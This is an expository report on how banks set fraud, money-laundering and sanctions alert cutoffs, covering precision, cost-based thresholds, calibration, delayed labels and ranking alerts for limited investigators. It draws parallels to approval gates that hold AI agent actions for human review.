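# Alert thresholds in fraud and anti-money-laundering review as a precedent for approving AI agent actions

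## What an alert threshold decides

An alert threshold is the score above which an automated system sends an item to a person for review. Banks and payment firms depend on these cutoffs because they handle far more transactions than people could read. People and firms in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments in the second half of 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *Payments statistics* (2026). Software lets nearly all payments through, blocks a few, and sends the small remainder to investigators. The cutoff determines how many payments investigators review and how much fraud never reaches them.

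Firms that deploy AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Some of those actions can do damage, and nobody has time to review them all first. Banks had to set cutoffs long before firms using agents did, and regulators and researchers have documented the results.

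### From score to outcome

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes the layers of control that a card payment in an online shop goes through. Within milliseconds, software checks the card's status and balance and applies a few simple rules that block the most obvious frauds. If the payment passes, the card issuer authorises it. After authorisation, a heavier analysis adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase, and computes a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. In *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, the score is typically a probability between 0 and 1. One rule in the handbook assigns a score of 0.95 to any payment made within an hour after another on a different continent.

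A payment that scores above the cutoff becomes an alert and joins a queue. An investigator opens it, looks through the card's recent payments, calls the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. That label becomes data for the next version of the model. The score takes less than a second to compute, but confirming a fraud with the cardholder can take days or weeks, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction*. So in this design the investigator is too late to stop the payment that raised the alert, but can block the card before the next one.

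Some systems have two cutoffs. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment processor's guide for merchants, describes a score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. It allows those that score 65 to 74, but merchants on some plans can send them to a queue for review. Payments below 65 normally go through. A payment that scores 65 carries almost the same risk as one that scores 64, but under the default cutoffs only the first can be queued for review.

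In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free up space on a company server, and the agent proposes a command that would delete a folder of old backups. The command first goes to an approval gate, which holds an agent's action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. A rule or a second model rates the command for likely harm. The gate would allow a command that only reads a file, and it might block outright a command that wipes the disk. Deleting one folder falls between these, so the gate shows the command to the user, who approves or refuses it.

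Approving an agent's action involves the same parts as reviewing a card payment: a score, a cutoff, an alert, a reviewer and an outcome. Some gates use a list of action types instead of a numerical score. The list also determines which actions need approval, but it can't be adjusted in small steps like a numerical cutoff. The card investigator works through a queue of alerts after the payments have gone ahead, whereas the agent's task pauses until the user answers, and the user is often the person who most wants the task finished.

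### Three systems inside one bank

The same payment may pass through fraud detection, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening, and a missed alert means something different in each.

Fraud detection protects the money of customers and the firms that handle their payments. The time available for review depends on the type of payment. For cards, according to *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021), alerts are processed after the payment is approved or declined. For wire transfers and bill payments, staff may have until the end of the business day or the payment's deadline.

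Who bears the loss also varies. In Cyprus, customers have historically borne around 95% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, which move money directly between accounts, while other parties bear most of the losses on cards, according to central bank figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). Across Europe, customers bore around 85% of credit-transfer losses in 2024, largely because scammers persuaded people to send the money themselves, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*. A bank that bears little of the loss presumably has less reason to pay for more reviews, unless a regulator gives it one.

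Transaction monitoring is the automated search of customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, usually after the money has moved. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury in several cases, including when transactions total $5,000 or more and the bank has reason to suspect laundering, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners share. An analyst who receives an alert can close it as benign, keep watching the customer or open a case, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026).

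The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review establishes that the activity is suspicious, not from the software's flag. Confirming that a crime took place is law enforcement's job, so the bank may never learn whether its suspicion was right. A "true" alert in transaction monitoring therefore often means one that led to a report, which is weaker evidence than a cardholder's word that a payment was not theirs. A missed case harms the victims of the underlying crime and society at large, but it causes the bank no direct loss, and any consequences for the bank come mainly through its regulator.

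The FFIEC manual also gives an example of a badly placed cutoff. A bank's filter for suspicious cash flags only daily totals above $10,000, which banks must already report. People who want to avoid that report commonly keep their deposits slightly below $10,000, so the filter misses them.

Sanctions screening enforces a legal ban on dealing with listed people, companies and places. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes it as comparing one string of text with another. The score therefore measures how closely a name resembles one on a list, and the amount of the payment is irrelevant. An alert is not by itself a sign of sanctions risk, since many people have similar names. Because liability is strict, meaning that a bank is liable for a violation whatever its intent or care, the guidance places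 the check before the bank commits to moving any funds. In this respect sanctions screening is the closest of the three to an agent's approval gate, because the payment has to wait for the result.

### What the base rate does to precision

Any cutoff produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags or blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it lets through. How many of each a bank gets depends partly on the model and partly on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful before screening.

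Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Its model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transactions. It therefore raises 900 true alerts and misses 100 frauds, but it also raises 9,990 false alerts (1% of 999,000). Investigators receive 10,890 alerts, and only about 8% of them concern fraud. This share is called the precision of the alerts. The table compares this case with three variations, for which the shares caught and flagged are also invented.

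| Case, per 1,000,000 transactions | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alerts | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless items | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Base rate ten times lower, same model and cutoff | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Lower cutoff: catches 95%, flags 3% | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 30,920 | 3.1% |
| Higher cutoff: catches 60%, flags 0.1% | 600 | 400 | 999 | 1,599 | 37.5% |

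When fraud becomes ten times rarer, the investigators' work hardly shrinks. At ten minutes an alert they would still spend about 1,680 hours, down from 1,815, and would find a tenth as many frauds. The general formula shows why. Write b for the base rate, r for the share of harmful items caught (the recall) and f for the share of harmless items flagged. Then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

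When b is very small, nearly all alerts come from the term containing f. In the starting case, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving f would lift it to about 15%. Axelsson (1999) likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that watch computer networks for break-ins.

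Actual card fraud is rarer than in the starting case. Cyprus Mail reports around nine million fraudulent payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 79% of them by card. Dividing these card frauds by the ECB's 47.8 billion card payments gives a rate of about 0.015%, or 150 in a million. 24.hu's *Hétszeresére nőtt a bankkártyás csalások száma Magyarországon négy év alatt* (2026) cites nearly 17 million frauds among some 111 billion payments with European cards, which gives the same rate. At that rate, the model in the table would have a precision of 1.3%. The true base rate is probably somewhat higher, since official fraud counts are likely to leave out attempts that banks blocked.

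Lowering the cutoff misses fewer frauds but raises more false alerts, and the number of false alerts per extra fraud caught changes with each step. Moving from the higher cutoff in the table to the starting case catches 300 more frauds and adds 8,991 false alerts, about 30 for each extra fraud. Moving from there to the lower cutoff catches only 50 more frauds and adds about 400 false alerts for each. Whether either step is worth taking depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a wasted review or a refused customer.

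Stripe has published rough figures for this trade-off in a tool for companies that issue cards, on a page it has since marked as deprecated. When the tool was set to prevent as much fraud as possible, 10–15% of flagged charges were fraudulent and it caught 25–30% of all fraud. When it was set to approve as many payments as possible, 25–30% of flagged charges were fraudulent and it caught 10–15% of all fraud. The trade-off runs in the same direction as in the table, but recall is far below 90%, so the worked example makes the model look better than it should.

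Precision can be high in some systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds. In production, 61% of the alerts from the older rules were worth the analysts' time, compared with more than 89% of those from the new system. A search for one narrow type of account can reach such figures if it starts from a group with a high base rate or flags only the clearest cases. These percentages do not show how many mules either system missed. The table assumes that investigators judge every alert correctly, which they do not.

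### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

People use the term "false positive rate" for two different fractions. One is the share of harmless transactions that are flagged, which in the starting case is 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. The other is the share of alerts that are false, which is 9,990 of 10,890, or about 92%.

Papers on classifiers usually use "false positive rate" to mean the share of harmless items flagged, while industry claims usually use it to mean the share of alerts that are false. *The Complete Guide to Fraud Detection with ML*, from the software vendor Kumo, says that a reader's fraud system probably has a 95% false positive rate, which it explains as 19 wasted investigations for every real case. This must be a share of alerts, because a bank could not operate if its system flagged 95% of harmless payments.

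Usage does not split cleanly between industry and academia, however. SEON's *False Positives*, a fraud vendor's dictionary entry, divides false positives by all positives, while LSEG's *False Positives*, from a company that sells sanctions screening, divides them by all legitimate transactions. The academic paper *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) calls the high false positive rate a major concern in transaction monitoring, then demonstrates it with precision figures. Socure's *False Positive Ratio* uses a third measure, the number of false positives for each true fraud, which is about 11 to 1 in the starting case. But its example of a 2 to 1 ratio is two flagged accounts, one of them fraudulent, which would be 1 to 1 by its own definition.

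The confusion matters most when someone compares an old system with a new one. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) compares a machine-learning model with a false-positive rate below 3% to rule-based systems with rates above 95%. If both numbers are shares of alerts, the improvement is enormous. If the 3% is a share of harmless transactions and the 95% is a share of alerts, the comparison does not show an improvement, because one system can have both rates. The model in the table flags only 1% of harmless transactions, yet 92% of its alerts are false.

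From here on, "false positive rate" means the share of harmless items that are flagged. If a source gives a share of alerts instead, this report calls it the share of alerts that are false, or precision, whatever name the source uses.

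## Card fraud cutoffs set from the cost of each error

If a bank can estimate the cost of each kind of error, it can calculate the cutoff that costs least. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a theoretical paper, gives the standard derivation for software that sorts items into two classes when one kind of mistake costs more than the other.

### Deriving the cutoff

Elkan starts from four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. For card fraud, write C(FP) for the cost of flagging a genuine payment, C(FN) for passing a fraudulent one, and C(TP) and C(TN) for correctly flagging a fraud and correctly passing a genuine payment. If a payment has fraud probability p, the expected cost of each decision is the average of its two possible costs, weighted by p and 1 − p. The bank should choose the cheaper decision. The two are equally expensive when p equals

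p* = (C(FP) − C(TN)) / (C(FP) − C(TN) + C(FN) − C(TP)).

If correct decisions cost nothing and a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff p* is 1/51, or about 2%. The bank should then flag even payments that are almost 98% likely to be genuine. Standard learning methods, which minimize the total number of errors, implicitly use a cutoff of 50%.

Sending a payment to a human reviewer costs money even when the suspicion is right, and the reviewer may still miss the fraud. Let A be the amount at risk, d the share of frauds that reviewers catch, r the cost of one review, and f the friction, meaning the cost of bothering a genuine customer with a delay, a phone call or a refusal. The expected costs are then:

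cost of passing = pA

cost of reviewing = r + (1 − p)f + p(1 − d)A

The bank pays r for every review, f only when the customer is genuine, and A only when the payment is fraudulent and the reviewer misses it. Reviewing is cheaper than passing when

p > (r + f) / (dA + f).

Suppose a review costs $4, friction costs $1 and reviewers catch 80% of the frauds they see. The cutoff is 5/81, or about 6.2%, for a $100 payment and 5/801, or about 0.62%, for a $1,000 payment. For a payment under $5 it is above 100%, so a review would not pay for itself even if fraud were certain.

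A is the amount a review can still save, which may differ from the amount of the payment. If investigators open a card alert after the payment has gone through, A is what the thief would have spent next. The formula also assumes that a reviewer is available for every payment above the cutoff and that every harm can be expressed in money. The second assumption is harder to defend for legal penalties or for damage done by an AI agent.

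### Why a single score cutoff fails

Suppose the bank in this example reviews every payment that scores above 2%. A $100 payment with a 5% chance of fraud goes to review. The review saves $4 on average (5% × 80% × $100) but costs $4.95, so the bank loses money. A $1,000 payment with a 1% chance of fraud goes through, although a review costing $4.99 would have saved $8 on average. Raising the cutoff would fix the first mistake but make the second kind more common, and lowering it would do the opposite.

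The bank can still use a single cutoff if it applies that cutoff to expected loss, which is the fraud probability multiplied by the amount. When friction is zero, the rule reduces to p × A > r/d. With the figures above, the bank would review any payment whose expected loss exceeds $5.

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a fraud system in use at Amazon and reject this multiplication as "straightforward (but wrong)". They object that it would send almost every expensive order to investigators, which could delay a genuine customer's large purchase. Their own formula adds the seller's profit margin. It assumes that a genuine order sent to investigation earns no margin, in effect treating it as a lost sale, so the cost of a false alarm grows with the price.

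With a 10% margin, a loss of 90% of the price on each missed fraud, and the same $4 and $1 as before, the cutoff is about 15% for a $100 order and 10.5% for a $1,000 order. It never falls below 10%, however expensive the order. With a margin of zero, the formula has the same form as the review rule above, and the cutoff for a $1,000 order falls to about 0.6%. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an investigation loses the sale. A retailer that holds an order for an hour probably keeps most of its customers, and if so, the true cutoff is well below 10%.

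### When a score is not a probability

The formula compares p with a cutoff calculated from amounts of money, so p must be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the payments that score 5% must turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank payments well without being calibrated. If a model doubled every probability, the ranking would not change, but a bank using the 6.2% cutoff would review $100 payments whose true probability of fraud was only 3.1%.

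In fraud detection, miscalibration often comes from the way developers prepare the training data. Because fraud is rare, they may discard most of the genuine payments, sometimes until half of what remains is fraud. A model trained on such data gives scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic. Elkan derives a correction that is simplest to state in odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the real odds of fraud and divided by the odds of fraud in the training data.

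For example, suppose that half of the training data were frauds and that the real base rate is 0.464%. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of fraud were 1 to 1 in the training data but are really about 0.0047 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0047, or about 0.042 to 1, which is a probability of about 4%. If a review costs €2.50, always works and causes no friction, the raw score would justify reviewing any such payment above €2.78, while the corrected score would justify it only above about €62.

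The correction assumes that only the rate of fraud has changed. Fraudsters change their methods, so a bank also needs to compare scores with confirmed outcomes from time to time.

### What tuning on money saved

Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013) tested these ideas in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, using data from a large European card processing company. They started with 80 million payments made in 2012 and selected a group of 750,000 in which fraud was unusually common, at 0.467%. They trained models on payments from January to October and tested them on 125,000 payments from November and December, including 600 frauds worth €148,562. They assigned a cost of €2.50 to each flagged payment and the full amount of the payment to each missed fraud.

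The table shows the results for their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent.

| Decision rule | Total cost in the test period |
|---|---|
| No fraud detection | €148,562 |
| Flag above 50% | €47,669 |
| Flag above a cutoff tuned to minimise cost | €45,504 |
| Treat every missed fraud as costing 100 reviews | €67,977 |
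| Use the actual amount, with uncorrected probabilities | €58,165 |
| Use the actual amount, with corrected probabilities | €36,634 |

Treating each missed fraud as costing the same as 100 reviews puts its cost at €250. This was nearly right on average, since the average fraud in the test period was €248, but using it still cost more than ignoring costs altogether. This was partly because the probabilities were uncorrected, which also made the rule based on actual amounts perform worse. With corrected probabilities, that rule cost the least, 23% less than the ordinary 50% cutoff.

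The winning rule caught fewer frauds, with recall almost 25% lower than with the tuned cutoff, but it saved €8,870 more because it caught the larger ones. The model with the best F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, saved hardly any money compared with using no model.

The ranking of the rules is probably more reliable than the exact savings. The random forest with corrected probabilities remained the cheapest when the researchers changed the review cost to €1 or €5. But 600 frauds are a small sample when a few large ones can determine the total, and the calculation leaves out customer friction and assumes that every flagged fraud is stopped. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (2014), a follow-up from the same group, found that training on the full dataset gave significantly better results than discarding genuine payments. It also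 reported that the card processor was building the method into its system.

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) had far more data, about 900 million transactions over roughly three years from BBVA, a large Spanish bank. They used software to generate more than 200 features for each payment. Some described the payment, and others summarised the card's history, such as the average amount spent and the usual time between purchases. They then trained a random forest and compared it with the bank's existing system on 1.852 million transactions.

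The first cutoff ignored payment amounts. It had the highest precision of the cutoffs that let the model catch at least 89% of frauds. The second cutoff applied to each payment's fraud probability multiplied by its amount.

| System | False positives | Missed frauds | Cost of false positives | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
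| New model, amounts ignored | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, probability × amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first version of the new model would have cost BBVA over €230,000 more than its old system, even though it raised precision from about 12% to 41% and missed only about 500 more frauds. It would have cost more because the frauds it missed were worth €122 on average, compared with €26 for those the old system missed. After retuning, the new model's precision fell to about 22%, but it cost about €190,000 less than the old system and produced 54% fewer false positives.

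All of the test payments came from cards with at least one fraudulent payment. About 2.3% of the payments on such cards were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full log. Precision would therefore be far lower on ordinary traffic than in these tests. This affects the comparison between the systems less, since all of them were tested on the same sample, but the researchers had not yet tried the model on live payments.

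### Where newer work puts the amount

The BBVA study used the transaction amount only when turning the model's scores into decisions. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) instead proposed methods that build the cost of each transaction into training, so that expensive frauds get more weight. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, points out that giving large frauds more weight usually also gives fraud as a whole more weight, and that this confound alone can change the results.

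Wu therefore held the total weight on fraud fixed and changed only how training spread it across frauds. On a real e-commerce dataset with a fraud rate of 3.5%, weighting by amount did not reliably beat an unweighted model. Multiplying the unweighted model's score by the payment amount after training had a much larger effect. When the system could flag only the top 1% of payments, the share of fraudulent dollars it caught rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. But the share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%, because the alerts included many more large genuine payments.

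A compromise, multiplying the score by the square root of the amount, caught 33.5% of fraudulent dollars and did less damage to the ranking of frauds above genuine payments. Wu does not call any of these orderings cost-optimal because the scores were not calibrated. The study's second dataset is weak evidence of what a bank could gain, since it was synthetic and so easy that the plain model already caught 99% of fraudulent dollars.

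Some recent work sets cutoffs without using transaction amounts. *SecureBank* (2025) tries every score in a validation sample as a cutoff and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, counting a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, a ratio the paper describes as an experimental assumption. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets a budget for false positives and continually recalculates the cutoff from recent scores to keep the false-alarm rate on budget as traffic changes. A bank can set such a budget without estimating costs, but the budget still implies a cost ratio. If the last step down to the budgeted cutoff adds 30 false alarms for each extra fraud caught, the bank is acting as if a missed fraud costs at least 30 times as much as a false alarm.

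The basic formula has changed little since 2001. Newer evidence favours using the amount to decide what to review, and gives less support for adding it to the training. The costs in the formula remain much less certain than the method.

### The cost of a wrongly declined payment

Researchers have worked more on estimating fraud probabilities than costs, although the formula uses both. Elkan (2001) noted in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* that neither is known for a new item. The hardest cost to estimate is f, the cost of refusing a genuine customer. A bank can record what a review costs and how much a thief took, but it rarely learns what a genuine customer did after a refusal.

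Wedge and colleagues added up the value of the genuine payments that each system flagged. They then assumed that half of those sales would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on the other half. This puts the cost of a false positive on a €100 payment at about €0.88, leaving out reviewers' time and any customers who stop using the card. About 72% of the €190,000 saving came from lower false-positive costs, so most of it depends on these assumptions.

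For the wider cost, they cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin, which put blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a seller that loses a $100 sale loses only its profit and keeps the goods, while a fraud can cost the full amount. With a 10% margin, $118 billion in blocked sales would be $11.8 billion in lost profit, and less if some of the customers paid another way. Javelin also reported that after a decline, 26% of shoppers shopped less at the merchant and 32% stopped altogether, but those shares don't show how much the shoppers would otherwise have spent. The researchers cite a blog post by Riskified, which sells fraud screening, for the claim that false positives may cost merchants more than fraud does.

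*False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) argues that earlier cost studies ignored false declines, and proposes a way to estimate their cost. The claim about earlier studies is too sweeping, given the BBVA estimate. The paper also repeats analysts' reports of "false positive rates" of 30–70% in online shopping, which presumably means the share of flagged payments that were legitimate.

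The cutoff depends heavily on f. For a $100 payment, with the other numbers as before, a rough value of $1 for f, close to the BBVA estimate, gives a cutoff of 6.2%. A value of $5, which is a merchant's loss if it has a 10% margin and half of the declined customers leave, gives 10.6%. A value of $20, which Elkan used in an illustration of card refusals, gives 24%.

If the bank believes that friction costs $1 when it really costs $20, it will review every $100 payment with a 6.2% to 24% chance of fraud, and each of these reviews will lose money on average. The bank expects to gain $3.10 from reviewing a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, but it loses an average of $14, because the $8 saved does not cover the $4 review and $18 of expected friction. The mistake is hard to notice because the bank sees the fraud it stopped but not the customers who switched to another card.

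The BBVA figures are sensitive to the same error. Retuning the new model by amount added about 80,000 false positives. If each had cost about €5.30 more than the researchers assumed, the retuned model would have lost its advantage over the version that ignored amounts. Friction has to be greater to raise the cutoff for a larger payment by as many percentage points. With f at $20, the cutoff for a $1,000 payment rises from 0.62% to 2.9%. This comparison assumes friction is the same for all amounts, but a customer refused a $1,000 purchase may well be angrier than one refused a $10 lunch.

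### Late labels and missing outcomes

Calibration needs confirmed outcomes, which banks get late. One common source is the chargeback, which reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used data in which a payment counted as fraud if the company's risk team had detected it, or if a customer had reported it from a card statement and an investigation had confirmed it. They considered these labels extremely accurate, except for small frauds that inattentive cardholders never noticed.

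A fraudulent payment counts as genuine in the data until a customer reports it. Suppose customers have so far reported only 60% of last month's frauds. A model fitted to that month's data would score a payment with a true fraud probability of 8% at about 4.8%. For a $100 payment, that is below the 6.2% cutoff, so the bank would let it through when it should have reviewed it. The bank can wait for the reports before training on a month's data, but then the training data won't include the newest kinds of fraud.

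Delay also limits what better software can achieve. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* tested whether institutions could catch more fraud by organised rings if they shared coded fingerprints of customers' devices. When confirmation came one day after the transaction, sharing raised the detection rate for ring fraud by 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 11.8). The paper concludes that the speed of confirmation, not the model, limits the gain. Confirmation usually takes longer than a day for frauds discovered only when a cardholder reads a statement.

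Fraud also changes over time. In his synthetic dataset, Wu found that the features behind a model's scores shifted from month to month nearly five times as much for frauds as for all traffic. A bank that watched only the overall figures would miss most of this shift, and it can't examine the frauds separately until their labels arrive. Because Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe a system until they find its cutoff and then place orders just below it, their system gives extra weight in training to labelled orders near the cutoff.

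Some fraudulent payments are never labelled, even when the fraud is reported. Wedge and colleagues had reports of 122,913 frauds using a card number but could match only 111,897 to a transaction in the bank's log, leaving about 9% without a labelled payment.

Blocking a payment creates a larger gap in the data, because no money moves and no chargeback follows. A genuine customer may call to complain or may pay with another card, and a thief will not call. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, it trains the next model to repeat its mistakes. If it leaves blocked payments out of the data, the model learns nothing from the payments that looked most suspicious. Either way, the bank cannot tell whether a score of 80% means an 80% chance of fraud, or how many genuine customers it turned away.

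A bank could estimate how many of the payments it blocks are genuine by letting through a small random share of those it would normally block. Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments of $100 a month and lets through another 200 chosen at random from those that score above the cutoff. If 120 of the 200 are fraudulent, the test costs up to $12,000 in fraud losses, and about 40% of the blocked payments, or some 4,000 a month, were probably genuine. Refusing those payments costs $4,000 a month if friction is $1 each, or $80,000 if it is $20 each.

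## Ranking alerts when investigators are few

The cost formula assumes that a reviewer is free for every payment above the cutoff, but a bank has a set number of investigators on shift, and the number of alerts changes from day to day. Suppose a bank's cutoff flags 1% of payments and its team can review 100 alerts a day. On a day with 7,000 payments, the team gets 70 alerts and is idle for almost a third of its shift. On a day with 15,000 payments, it gets 150 alerts and leaves 50 unread. If those 50 carry over, the next day starts with half a day's backlog, and thieves have longer to use the cards. If the bank is holding the payments under a legal time limit, the alerts expire and the payments go through without review.

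Adjusting the cutoff helps, though perhaps not by much. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) compared fixed cutoffs in retail banking with one that a learning program adjusted. It counted "over-alerts" and "under-alerts", presumably alerts above or below the number that suited the staff. The best fixed cutoff produced 727 of these in October and 2,135 in December, while the adjusted cutoff produced 607 and 1,974. The average monthly improvement was 9.6%, much smaller than the rise from October to December.

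A bank could also hold precision (the share of alerts that are correct) steady instead of the cutoff, but this can leave investigators with almost nothing to do. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) mainly sets cutoffs so that about 90% of alerts are correct. About 12 in every 10,000 transactions were laundering, but at that setting the paper's random forest raised 0.44 alerts per 10,000 transactions and caught 3.3% of the laundering. The paper's other rule limits the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions and catches as much laundering as it can within that limit. This fits the workload to the team, but it treats all alerts as equally slow to review and all missed cases as equally serious.

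### Loss avoided per minute of review

A bank with too few investigators can rank its alerts by the net saving per minute of review. For each alert, it estimates the net saving from a review, which is pdA − (1 − p)f − r in the cost formula, and divides it by t, the minutes the review will take. Investigators start with the highest-ranked alert and work down the list until they run out of time or reach an alert with no net saving.

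The table lists six invented alerts. To keep the sums short, we assume that reviewers catch every fraud they see, friction is zero and the bank has already paid the team's wages. A review therefore prevents the payment's full expected loss.

| Alert | Fraud probability | Amount | Review time | Expected loss | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $200 | 30 min | $180 | $6 |
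| B | 75% | $1,000 | 30 min | $750 | $25 |
| C | 50% | $1,050 | 15 min | $525 | $35 |
| D | 20% | $3,000 | 15 min | $600 | $40 |
| E | 6% | $15,000 | 45 min | $900 | $20 |
| F | 1% | $12,000 | 15 min | $120 | $8 |

The team has 60 minutes. It works down the list and skips any alert that no longer fits.

| Alerts ranked by | Alerts reviewed | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A, B | $930 |
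| Amount | E, F | $1,020 |
| Expected loss | E, D | $1,500 |
| Expected loss per minute | D, C, B | $1,875 |

If the team ranks alerts by probability of fraud, it will spend half the hour on alert A, which is almost certainly fraud but involves only $200. Ranking by expected loss puts E first, the alert with the most at stake, but E takes 45 minutes, and the team could save more money by reviewing B and C in that time.

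The same choice can be written as a cutoff. Alert B, the last one reviewed, saves $25 a minute, and E, the best one left out, would have saved $20. If the bank charged every review $22 for each minute and reviewed only the alerts that saved more than their charge, it would pick D, C and B again. Write λ for this charge. The rule for reviewing a payment becomes

p > (r + λt + f) / (dA + f).

This is the unconstrained cutoff with λt added to the cost of a review. When investigators are idle, λ is zero and the two cutoffs are the same. As investigators get busier, λ rises and so does the cutoff, most steeply for slow reviews of small payments. When λ is $22 a minute, the cutoff is 6.6% for alert E, 66% for alert B and 330% for alert A. Because A's cutoff is above 100%, the team should not review it even if fraud were certain.

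The charge also shows how much extra staff time is worth. Another 45 minutes would let the team review E and save $900, so hiring saves money if an investigator costs less than $20 a minute. If λ stays far above wages for months, the bank has too few investigators. Ranking alerts reduces the damage from a shortage but doesn't excuse it, and US authorities have punished a bank for limiting its money-laundering alerts to match its staffing.

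Sorting by saving per minute isn't always optimal, because investigators can't review half an alert. With only 45 minutes, they would follow the sorted list and review D, C and F, which saves $1,245. Reviewing D and B would also fit and would save $1,350. The difference shrinks when a team handles hundreds of short reviews. A harder problem is that alerts arrive throughout the day, so the bank has no complete list to sort at ten in the morning. A cutoff based on λ still works, because the bank can estimate the charge from recent days and raise it when the queue grows.

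Wu tested a ranking of this kind that multiplied fraud scores by payment amounts and treated every review as taking the same time. Review time is probably the easiest input to measure, since case-management software can record when an investigator opens and closes an alert.

### Precision in the top k

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, modelled a card fraud team that can check k alerts a day. The system sends investigators the k payments with the highest fraud probability, and the researchers judged a model by its precision on those alerts. They preferred to count cards instead of payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all of the card's recent payments at once.

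The number of frauds limits how high this measure can go. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives an example on simulated data in which 26 of the 100 payments ranked most suspicious on one day were fraudulent. Only 55 frauds took place that day, so even a perfect model would have scored 55%.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the labels for all other payments arrived a week later. Each model could therefore learn from a few recent labels from investigators and many older ones. The table gives the results for the 2014–2015 data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

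| What the model learned from | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' recent labels only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Older labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one training set | 25% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 37% | 0.94 |
| Every label from the past week, which no bank could have | 30% | 0.96 |

The model with the best AUC was not the most useful to investigators. AUC measures ranking across all payments, nearly all of which are ordinary, but investigators see only the top of the list. Their own labels come from payments about as suspicious as the ones they will see the next day. Pooling these labels with millions of older ones leaves them little influence, whereas training a separate model on them gives them half the weight. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had already found on two card datasets that keeping investigators'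 labels separate could substantially improve alert precision.

The researchers also raised the number of cards checked from 100 to 300 a day. On the 2013 data, precision as a share of the best possible score rose from 40% to 48%, and they concluded that more feedback improves detection. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because on days with fewer fraudulent cards than checks, their measure equals the share of fraudulent cards caught, which rises with more checks even if the model doesn't improve.

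Precision in the top k also ignores the amount of money at stake. In the six-alert example, ranking by probability gives the highest precision, an expected 83% compared with 48% for ranking by expected loss per minute, but it saves half as much money. The researchers defend precision because investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false. This is a real problem, but a bank could include it in the ranking as friction for the reviewer and still account for the amounts.

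### Labels that come only from alerts

When a model's scores determine which payments investigators see, they also determine most of the model's recent training data. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, none of these payments reach the top 100, so no investigator labels them, and the model keeps scoring them low until cardholders complain.

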